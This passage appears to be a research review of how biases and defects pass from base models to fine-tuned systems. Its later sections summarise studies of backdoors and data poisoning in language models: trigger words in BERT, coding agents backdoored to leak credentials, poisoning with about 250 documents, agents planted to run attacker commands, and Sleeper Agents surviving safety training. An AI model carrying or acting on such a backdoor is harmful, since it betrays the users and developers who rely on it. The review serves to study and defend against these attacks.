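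Even a perfect family tree would omit models that influenced another model without supplying its weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system for finding such models. An AI agent collects the official reports, model cards and code for a release and lists the models and datasets they mention. It then works out which names refer to the same thing and records a dependency only if it can attach a supporting passage. The agent repeats the process for each model or dataset it finds, and people resolve conflicts that the system cannot.

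ModSleuth recovered 1,060 dependencies from four unusually well-documented releases, with chains up to eight steps long. For example, the small language model SmolLM3 was trained on a mathematics dataset that depends on a classifier trained with Meta's Llama. Fine-tuning data for another model, DR Tulu, trace back to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 through a system called ScholarQA. In several cases, ModSleuth pieced together public information to find a dependency that the developers themselves had not known about.

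These dependencies are much weaker evidence of inheritance than copied weights. If a classifier trained with Llama helps select web pages for a dataset, a flaw in Llama might affect the selection slightly or not at all, and later steps may dilute any effect. The count is also a lower bound, because ModSleuth can only find what developers have published. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer disclosed little.

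Other ways of tracing ancestry have the same limitation. Hong and colleagues mapped 15 families of language models by hand, choosing only those with public technical reports. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes supply chains in which several companies contribute models, data and services, often disclosing little about what depends on what.

### From downloads to use

A family tree of models counts a popular model and an abandoned experiment equally. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 to estimate which models people use. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Because the platform's metadata often omit a model's parent, they also paid trained annotators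 to record the origins of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

One of their measures of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It equals the probability that two random downloads are of the same model, or from the same developer if the shares are calculated by developer. Among models released in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the most popular, with 2.8% of downloads. The probability that two downloads were of the same model must therefore have been below 3%.

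But the index treats every uploaded version as a separate model. Three groups that mostly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads that year. If two people download different conversions of one base model, the index records no overlap, even though almost any defect in the base would reach both.

For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead credited each download to the developer of the original base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI together held 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, while developers outside the top twenty went from 20% of downloads to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen group accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

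Longpre and colleagues call downloads an imperfect proxy for use. Software can inflate the numbers. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads one of Meta's old models in its routine tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. To remove such traffic, the researchers often counted downloads only in the year after a model's release, which also excludes later downloads of old models still in use. Download counts also don't show whether a model runs on a hobbyist's laptop or in a bank's service for millions of customers.

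Most use doesn't involve downloads. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models, whose owners do not release the weights, account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Customers of these models cannot inspect the weights, and a company that builds a product on one may not tell its customers which model it uses.

Surveys of buyers can reveal some of this. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, and according to second-hand accounts, the three largest providers supplied 44% of the models. If so, the chance that two models picked at random came from the same provider was between 6% and 19%, depending on how the 44% was divided among the three. The chance that they shared a base model could be lower, because a provider may offer several base models, or higher, because different providers may sell products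 built on the same one.

Buying from several providers may give less protection than it seems to, according to *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that the report distinguishes concentration, where many organisations depend on one supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where systems with no supplier in common fail in the same way. Correlation is harder to notice because there may be no single outage. An insurer might see only similar claims, complaints and lawsuits against companies with no obvious connection.

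The evidence for this is 50 interviews with experts between July and September 2026. Thirty-six were with Zurich executives, and according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, Zurich commissioned the study. The University of St. Gallen's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), describes how seemingly independent systems "can" share weaknesses, while Moneycab reports the stronger claim that diversification gives companies a false sense of security. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn what worries an insurer, but establishing how often separate systems make the same mistakes requires running them on the same cases and comparing their errors.

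## Experiments on whether bias survives adaptation

To test for inheritance, researchers put two bases, one with the bias and one without, through the same adaptation and measure the bias again. If $M_1$ is the biased base, $M_0$ the control, $A$ the adaptation, $D$ the task data and $B$ the measure of bias, the inherited part is

$$B(A(M_1, D)) - B(A(M_0, D)).$$

Suppose a screening tool built on the biased base model has a wrongful rejection rate 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the same tool built on the control model has a gap of 7 points. Then only 2 of the 9 points come from the biased base. Someone who tested only the first tool, and knew its base was biased, would probably attribute all 9 points to the base.

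A suitable control is hard to find. Researchers can plant a bias in one copy of a base model and leave it out of another, which isolates the bias but is artificial. They can try to remove the bias from a base model that already has it. They can also use a control that starts from random weights instead of pretrained ones, but it lacks everything else the base model learned, so any difference may have a cause other than the bias.

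### Task data with the same bias

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used the last two kinds of control with RoBERTa, on two tasks for which earlier work had found biased results. In one, a classifier had to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from each of over 400,000 online biographies. The pronouns had been removed, so the classifier could pick up gender only from other words, such as "mother". Even so, it recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". The other task was to flag toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The bias in that task was a tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, for example with the word "gay".

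The base model, RoBERTa, had biases similar to those of the fine-tuned classifiers. For occupations, Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he", correcting for how probable each pronoun was with the occupation hidden. The more strongly RoBERTa associated an occupation with men, the worse the fine-tuned classifier tended to do on women in it. The correlation was 0.43, and the corresponding correlation for the groups in the toxicity task was 0.59. These correlations do not by themselves show that the classifiers inherited their biases from RoBERTa.

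Steed and colleagues then altered the base model and fine-tuned it again. They added random noise to its word vectors. They applied SentDebias at up to fifty times its usual strength. This method finds the directions in which the vectors of gendered words differ and subtracts them. They also replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

The gaps between men and women hardly changed. The pattern of gaps across the 28 occupations had a correlation with the original pattern of 0.93 with random weights and 0.96 with the strongest level of SentDebias. The gaps also stayed about as large as before, which a correlation alone would not show. The toxicity classifiers changed more. With random weights, the correlation was 0.64 and the typical bias shrank a little, although the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. This comparison is harder to interpret because the toxicity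 classifier's accuracy fell from 94.3% with pretraining to 67.4% without it, whereas accuracy for occupations fell only from 86.3% to 80.4%.

A regression across all these versions suggested that the task data was the main source of bias. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates, while a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women was associated with a 6.5% change. In the toxicity task, false alarms rose 3.7% with a fairly large increase in the base model's negative associations with a group, and 6.3% with a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of the group.

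Removing bias from the base model helped little in this experiment, and fine-tuning did not remove the bias either. The biographies contained the same stereotypes as RoBERTa's pretraining data, and a classifier trained without the pretraining data still learned them.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging about fixing the base model. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tuned a language model on one or more tasks with an added objective that discouraged bias. They then gave it a new final layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another task without that objective. They tried this with hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference (working out whom a word such as "she" refers to), and found that the first round of training could still reduce bias after the second. Steed and colleagues consider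 this compatible with their own results, since in both cases fine-tuning overwrote some of what the base model had learned. Training against bias on a real task may also change how the model processes a whole text, whereas SentDebias only removes a few directions from the model's vectors and leaves many other clues to gender.

### Cues that are missing from the task data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found much clearer inheritance. They worked with images and planted the bias themselves, by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They trained one network on the altered photographs and another on the originals, and adapted both to other image tasks whose training data contained no yellow squares. (The square resembles the trigger of a backdoor, but they used it here as a stand-in for ordinary biases.) Their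 measure was the chance that adding the square would make the adapted classifier $C$ misclassify an image it had got right:

$$\Pr\big[C(T(x)) \neq y \,\big|\, C(x) = y\big],$$

where $T$ adds the square to image $x$ and $y$ is the correct label.

With frozen features, the classifiers built on the altered base were consistently more sensitive to the square than those built on the clean one. With full fine-tuning, the difference was smaller but still present. Planting the square in more of the dog photographs made the base more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted classifiers. A developer therefore can't assume that a weak bias in the base will be negligible after adaptation.

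Salman and colleagues also tested more realistic cues. In one experiment, they trained the base to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which dogs appeared with people and cats did not. They then adapted it with 970 new photographs of dogs and cats without people. The adapted classifier was still more likely to label a picture "dog" when it included a person, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. Even a base trained only on pictures without people was slightly sensitive to them, perhaps because of other objects that tend to appear alongside people. Without that control, the inherited effect would have looked larger than it was.

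In another experiment, the base model learned to judge whether a face was old or young from 10,000 photographs. Old men outnumbered old women by four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. After adaptation to photographs of equal numbers of old and young women, the model still tended to judge men as old. This again happened with both methods.

The biases in the last set of tests came from ordinary training data rather than being planted. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs associate a chain-like pattern with the label "chain-link fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, has neither label. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 and then laid a chain pattern over the test images, its predictions shifted heavily towards certain classes. A network trained only on CIFAR-10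 showed no such shift. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of task data alone doesn't explain why the bias survived.

However, almost all of these results come from ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test on CIFAR-10 with other architectures. The bias again survived with frozen features, but under full fine-tuning every other architecture seemed more resistant to it than ResNet-18.

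### Why the two designs gave different results

A simple classifier shows why a cue can survive if it is missing from the task data. Let the classifier compute the probability of "dog" as $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $x$ lists the features of an image, $w$ holds their weights and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. An example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

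where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is a multiple of $x_i$ itself. If one feature records whether there is a yellow square, and no image in the task data has one, that feature is zero in every $x_i$ and its weight never changes. Suppose the base gave it a weight of 2. However long the fine-tuning lasts, adding a yellow square will still multiply the odds of "dog" by $e^2$, or about 7.

Salman and colleagues generalise this argument. Fine-tuning leaves such a classifier unchanged in every direction at right angles to all the task examples. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than features. In a deep network the argument holds only roughly, because the same weights process the square and everything else. Training on pictures without squares can therefore change the response to squares by accident, which fits the weaker but persistent effect under full fine-tuning.

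In the occupation task, by contrast, clues to gender appeared throughout the biographies. Fine-tuning therefore repeatedly adjusted the weights that processed those clues, and the resulting bias depended mostly on the biographies.

Another test by Steed and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed every comment that mentioned one of the groups from the toxicity data, so the fine-tuning data contained no words like "gay". The classifier built on RoBERTa kept nearly the same pattern of biases, with a correlation of 0.93. For a classifier trained from random weights, the correlation was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. In this case the bias did come from the base model. But a few mentions in the task data were enough to give the random-weight classifier the same biases as the pretrained one.

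A base model's bias seems most likely to survive adaptation when the task data don't cover the relevant cue. Otherwise, the task data seem to largely determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that fits this pattern for a different defect, wrong labels in the pretraining data. Wrong labels always hurt the adapted model on inputs unlike its task data, but they hurt it on similar inputs only when more than 10% of the pretraining data was mislabelled.

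This suggests that adding the cue to the task data without the misleading association could remove the bias. Salman and colleagues tried this by putting yellow squares on task images at random, regardless of class. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but some of it remained when the features were frozen. The base model had probably combined the square with useful information in the same features, and a new final layer cannot separate the two.

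Balancing the data worked less well for gender. When Salman and colleagues added photographs of men to the set of old and young women, a classifier on frozen features still associated men with old age. Their main text describes this set as half men, but the appendix seems to describe it as one fifth men, so it's unclear how strong the correction was. Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men's and women's biographies within each occupation and fine-tuned all of RoBERTa, but the gaps still correlated at 0.94 with the original gaps. Gender is harder to balance than a yellow square, which a researcher can scatter at random, because it shows up in many words and contexts, and equal numbers of biographies do not change how those biographies describe men and women.

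### Whether shared components fail the same people

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether several classifiers fail the same people, which bias in one classifier can't show. Their measure, the outcome homogenisation ratio, is 1 when joint failures are as common as expected by chance. They first studied the effect of shared training data. On their largest dataset, a US census survey of 3.6 million people, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, what their income was relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. A joint failure was a person whom all three models got wrong.

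The experiment drew its training data in two ways. In the shared version, all three models learned from the same people, for example 1,000 of them. In the separate version, each model learned from its own random sample of 1,000 from the same survey. Even the separate samples come from the same population, so the two versions differ only subtly, and the comparison should if anything understate the effect of sharing.

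Bommasani and colleagues ran the comparison with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials. They repeated it on 1,000 German loan contracts and the records of 21,790 American law students. Models trained on the same people's data generally had more joint failures than models trained on separate samples, although their individual error rates were almost identical. Exceptions occurred particularly in the census data, where separate samples sometimes gave equal or higher ratios. Because joint failures are rare, a few people can change the ratio substantially.

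The ratio was also consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. The models failed some of the same people without failing any one race much more often than chance would predict.

For shared base models, Bommasani and colleagues expected that the more pretrained weights two systems had in common, the more their failures would overlap. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, with one classifier detecting earrings and another necklaces. They built the pair in three ways: on CLIP's frozen features, by fine-tuning CLIP, and by training a network of the same design from random weights. (They had also tried glasses and neckties, but the classifiers made so few mistakes on these that nobody failed all four tasks.)

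The result was almost the reverse of the expected one. The pair trained from random weights had the most overlap, even though they had no base in common. Classifiers on frozen features came next, and the fine-tuned ones had the least.

The language test used RoBERTa for four tasks, including sorting news articles and detecting hate speech. The texts came from different sources and had no people in common, so Bommasani and colleagues could group them only by whether they contained words such as "she" or "he". Frozen features again gave the highest ratio. Full fine-tuning gave about the same ratio as BitFit, a method that trains only the bias terms and leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged. The proportion of weights that models share is evidently a poor guide to how much their failures will overlap. The test compared ways of adapting a shared base but had no version with random weights,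 so it cannot show whether sharing a base is worse than not sharing one.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from random weights learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP's much broader pretraining protected the other classifiers from them. On this view, the vision test was another test of shared data, and the random-weight networks were not a control without sharing, because both had learned from the same photographs.

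Their first experiments support this explanation by showing that shared training data can increase joint failures. Steed and colleagues found that classifiers with and without pretraining had nearly the same gaps after learning from the same biographies, which supports it too. But it does not explain the whole ranking. Fine-tuned models can learn more of the photographs' quirks than classifiers on frozen features can, so if only those quirks mattered, the fine-tuned models should have had more overlap. They had less, so something else must also have affected the overlap. The limits of the frozen features are a plausible candidate, since neither classifier could detect what those features left out.

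Another possibility is that less capable classifiers all fail on some photographs because they are hard, for instance when long hair covers both the ears and the neck. The ratio corrects for overall accuracy but not for photographs that are hard in both tasks. A more direct test would use two bases, such as CLIP and a model that another group pretrained on different images. Researchers could adapt both with the same photographs, then compare pairs of classifiers that share a base with pairs that do not. They could also give each classifier in a pair its own photographs, to separate the effect of the task data from that of the base.

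### When the base's developer builds in fairness

Inheritance can also be less direct. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when one developer makes a base model fair by some definition and another then fine-tunes it for other purposes. The experiment used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to identify the type of bird, and the background stands in for race or sex as something that should not affect the answer.

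They trained both the base and the adapted model to minimise

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{unfairness},$$

with $\alpha$ anywhere from 0 to 25.6 and three definitions of unfairness. One was a gap in how often the model answers "water bird" on the two backgrounds. Closing this gap can cost a lot of accuracy. If 90% of the birds on water and 10% of those on land were water birds, and the backgrounds were equally common, a model that gave the answer equally often on both would have to be wrong at least 40% of the time.

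Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found that fine-tuning could undo the fairness of the base model, as one might expect from the earlier experiments. But the more strongly they constrained the base model to be fair, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. The fairness definition used for the base model also affected these combinations more than the one used during fine-tuning.

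A theorem in the same paper covers models that put a new final layer on frozen features. If the base has almost removed the influence of an attribute, the new layer needs large weights to restore it. Large weights can also make the model depend more on other attributes, including one that the second developer wants it to ignore. The theorem gives the direction of this effect, but the size depends on constants that differ from model to model.

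An adapted model may therefore lose the property its base was trained for and still be worse because of that training, which a test of that property alone would miss. The experiment used bird pictures and ResNet-18, so it is only suggestive about social bias. A very strong constraint may also have made the base worse in general, in which case the adapted model's problems would have little to do with fairness itself.

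### Prompting and larger models

None of these experiments adapted a model by prompting, and all of them used models that are small by current standards. The CLIP model in Bommasani and colleagues' tests has 150 million weights, fewer than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to the much larger chat models that many companies now adapt mainly with written instructions.

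There is some reason to expect prompted systems to inherit more bias, because prompting cannot change the model's weights. But post-training may have altered the bias before the application developer saw the model. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, was about 18% less accurate on medical questions in languages other than English. That weakness would presumably reach any medical chatbot that simply passed its users' questions to the model. But the figure doesn't show which stage of training caused the weakness, or whether a chatbot with another base would have done better. Researchers could check the second point without any new training by giving the same instructions and questions to models with different bases.

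| Bias or other property | Adaptation | What survived | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gaps in recognising occupations | Full fine-tuning on biographies with the same bias | The gaps remained, but were much the same without pretraining | Steed and colleagues |
| Association of certain groups with toxicity | Full fine-tuning, with no mention of the groups in the task data | Nearly the whole pattern of bias, which disappeared without pretraining | Steed and colleagues |
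| Reduced bias after special training of the base | Full fine-tuning on a new task | Some of the reduction | Jin and colleagues |
| Yellow square, missing from the task data | Frozen features | The bias, in every architecture tested | Salman and colleagues |
| Yellow square, missing from the task data | Full fine-tuning | A weaker bias, mostly in ResNet-18 | Salman and colleagues |
| Yellow square, placed at random in the task data | Frozen features | Part of the bias | Salman and colleagues |
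| Yellow square, placed at random in the task data | Full fine-tuning | Little or nothing | Salman and colleagues |
| Association of dogs with people, or of men with old age | Frozen features or full fine-tuning, with no people or no men in the task data | The bias, with both methods | Salman and colleagues |
| ImageNet's chain-link and tennis-ball cues | Frozen features or full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | The bias, which was absent without pretraining | Salman and colleagues |
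| Joint failures among systems with the same base | Frozen features or fine-tuning | More overlap with frozen features, but most of all without pretraining in the vision test | Bommasani and colleagues |
| Fairness built into the base | Fine-tuning with other aims | Not necessarily the fairness, but a cost in accuracy | Hopkins and colleagues |
| Weaker medical answers in languages other than English | Prompting | The weakness was present in GPT-3.5, with its origin unknown | Chen and colleagues |

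## Experiments on planted defects and shared security weaknesses

In the experiments on bias, a base model's bias was most likely to survive when the task data lacked the cue that set it off. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a base model can create the same condition deliberately by choosing a trigger that hardly any developer's task data will contain.

With a shared base, an attacker can also use one backdoor to reach every model adapted from it, without breaking into any of those systems or knowing who runs them. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Leak Away* that a weakness in a released model could also threaten systems that nobody has deployed yet. Both risks depend on the weakness surviving adaptation.

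It is easier to test whether a backdoor passes from a base model to the systems built on it than to test the same for an ordinary bias. Researchers know the trigger, so they can measure the success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A control model without the backdoor normally has a success rate close to zero, so if a derived system shows the behaviour, there is little doubt that it came from the base model.

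### Backdoors in downloaded models

In an early test, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*) planted a backdoor in BERT by altering its weights so that a few rare words would control the answer of a classifier built on it. They then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. In a classifier that judged film reviews, the words turned every negative verdict into a positive one, compared with 4% of negative verdicts when BERT was unaltered. Accuracy on normal reviews fell only from 92.9% to 92.3%. The backdoor worked just as well when the attacker had prepared it with reviews from other websites.

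The trigger words worked less well on a spam filter. They got spam past it about 60% of the time, perhaps because spam usually contains many other signs that it is spam.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested programming agents with a planted backdoor. When a certain comment appeared in the code the agent was reading, the backdoor made it send a file of secret credentials to an attacker. Companies do build programming agents on other companies' models. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 on a released model, Kimi K2.5, though that case did not involve an attack.

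Zhan and colleagues then trained the models as the developer would, first fine-tuning them on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks and then using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The ordinary backdoor had worked every time before this training. The table gives its success rate afterwards, and the rate for a version the attacker had hardened to withstand later training.

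| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In a second test, which placed the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's backdoor success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from only 100 inputs, so the rise may be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

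A success rate of 7% may still be dangerous, because an agent that encounters the trigger ten times, with an independent 7% chance each time, has a 52% chance of leaking the credentials at least once.

The attack on the largest model was not very stealthy, however. The original model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored one solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would have had good reason to reject the backdoored model, even without suspecting a backdoor.

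A planted defect can survive fine-tuning without a noticeable drop in accuracy. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model reveal its hidden instructions, and reports that it still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The resulting classifier was 91.55% accurate, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base.

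### Poisoned pretraining data

Developers collect pretraining text from the web, where almost anyone can post, so an attacker could try to plant a backdoor through that text instead of publishing a model.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They tested four planted behaviours, each in its own set of models.

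Three of the four behaviours survived. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, and in some models it still worked on every prompt. It remained clearly effective when only 0.001% of the pretraining text was poisoned. Another backdoor made the model repeat private text from its prompt. In the larger models, it extracted more text than a well-known handwritten attack did from clean models. The third behaviour was a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas, or a preference for some product. It had no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The fourth, a backdoor for bypassing the model's safety training, did not measurably survive.

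Poisoning a very small share of a model's training text can be enough to plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. By comparison, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would mean 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

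The larger models had seen over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the backdoor. If this holds for still larger models, poisoning becomes easier as training sets grow, because the attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. But Souly and colleagues measured these backdoors at the end of pretraining and did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it.

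Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of web text and trained models of three sizes on it. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert anything once the agent was in use.

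The finished agent with 4 billion weights ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. Agents trained without the poison never ran the command.

These figures are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave the model one try per input. If every request were equally likely to set off the backdoor, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 tries would mean a chance of slightly under 8% per try. The average chance per try is higher if some requests are more likely to set it off than others. Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

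The amount of poison by itself is also a poor predictor of the attack's success. When the same amount was written in a different way, the attack's success rate on the largest agent was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to insert into the agent's input, it was 10.5%. In a single training run with that trigger, only 2,500 poisoned documents resulted in a success rate of 1.4%.

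The backdoor was barely visible in the base model, which had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It emerged during the first round of fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have missed a defect that their own fine-tuning would bring out. General ability tests would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned and clean base models scored almost the same.

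### Backdoors and safety training

Developers use safety training to stop a model from behaving harmfully, but it may not remove a harmful backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made models insert security flaws into code. According to Zhan and colleagues, these backdoors remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

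Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker may never get that kind of access, and a backdoor planted this way may not behave like one that a model picks up from a few malicious web pages.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, safety training overwrote the backdoor meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The trigger still often made the answers incoherent, but they were no less safe than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the planted behaviour properly.

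Later work makes that explanation less convincing as a general one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a similar backdoor during fine-tuning in four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training with either of two standard methods, DPO and PPO, then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models.

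Some of the backdoor remained, though, and Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning the preference data as well could restore it. With PPO, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or 5% of the preference data alone had little effect on the final model, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor. Someone who tested each dataset separately would have concluded that neither was dangerous.

These results probably differ from those for agents because the preference training taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the backdoor made them do. It gave them much less practice at deciding when to download a program or upload a file.

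### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Let $L_B(\theta)$ be the model's loss when the correct answer to a triggered input is taken to be the one the attacker wants. The lower this loss, the stronger the backdoor. Let $L_T(\theta)$ be the loss on the developer's own training data. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_T(\theta).$$

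Kurita and colleagues derive this formula, and Zhan and colleagues use a similar analysis. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves the model on the developer's task weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor almost unchanged. If they point in similar directions, the developer strengthens the backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning does little to correct the weights that detect a trigger if the trigger never appears in the task data, as with the yellow square. In BERT, for example, the input-table row for such a word hardly changes. Kurita and colleagues expected a word as common as "the" to make a poor trigger because fine-tuning would change its row more. But other weights handle both triggered and normal inputs, so training on normal inputs can still erode a backdoor, as it did in the programming agents.

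A backdoor's survival also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. When Kurita and colleagues increased the step size from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of the backdoor in their film-review classifier fell from 100% to 65%. Large steps can also damage useful behaviour. With the larger step size and smaller batches of training examples, the accuracy of a classifier with no backdoor fell from 92.9% to 90.9%. In Zhan and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights, more fine-tuning on the same data weakened the backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

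How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on its initial strength, and success rates near 100% can hide large differences in strength. Suppose the log-odds of the attacker's answer are 6 in one model and 10 in another, giving success rates of 99.8% and 99.995%. If fine-tuning lowers both log-odds by 6, the success rates fall to 50% and 98%. This could help explain why Souly and colleagues saw backdoors that all began near 100% fade at different speeds under clean training, although they did not identify the cause.

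The effect of model size on backdoor survival is less clear. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and Souly and colleagues report the same for *Sleeper Agents*. But the rates in Zhan and colleagues' agents rose and then fell with size, and the largest model came from a newer family, so size was not the only difference. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no surviving backdoor at any size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, where survival increased steadily with size, larger models may have been better at retaining the backdoor, or they may have learned a stronger one during pretraining. The experiment cannot easily separate these explanations because the backdoor was hard to detect before fine-tuning.

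Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a fine-tuned model has about a 50% chance of inheriting backdoors and similar weaknesses from its base model. This average is of little use to a developer because survival ranges from near 0% to 100%, depending on the backdoor and the later training.

### From planted defects to real ones

These experiments are strong evidence that ordinary adaptation does not reliably remove a backdoor. They are weaker evidence about defects such as stereotypes, because the task data often contain the cues for them, as the biographies did in the experiments on occupations.

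The false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted are closer to an ordinary defect, because they had no trigger and showed up whenever someone asked about the subject. A mistake that is common on the web and that post-training doesn't address would probably survive in much the same way, whether or not anyone planted it.

In laboratory poisoning experiments, researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them through a developer's web crawler and filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that earlier research had ignored how filtering and other data preparation affect planted text. They developed a method for estimating how much of it ends up in training data, and concluded that attackers could feasibly plant it in websites' public comment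 sections. This makes the laboratory results more relevant, although it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a model this way.

The models in the pretraining experiments were also small. The largest had 13 billion weights, and the largest that researchers followed through post-training had 7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect models at the scale of the leading developers to be at least as vulnerable, but testing this would take far more computing power. They note that developers now often add a stage of higher-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that nobody knows how this affects a backdoor. Their backdoor always produced one fixed command, so it is uncertain whether more flexible behaviour, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program, would last as well.

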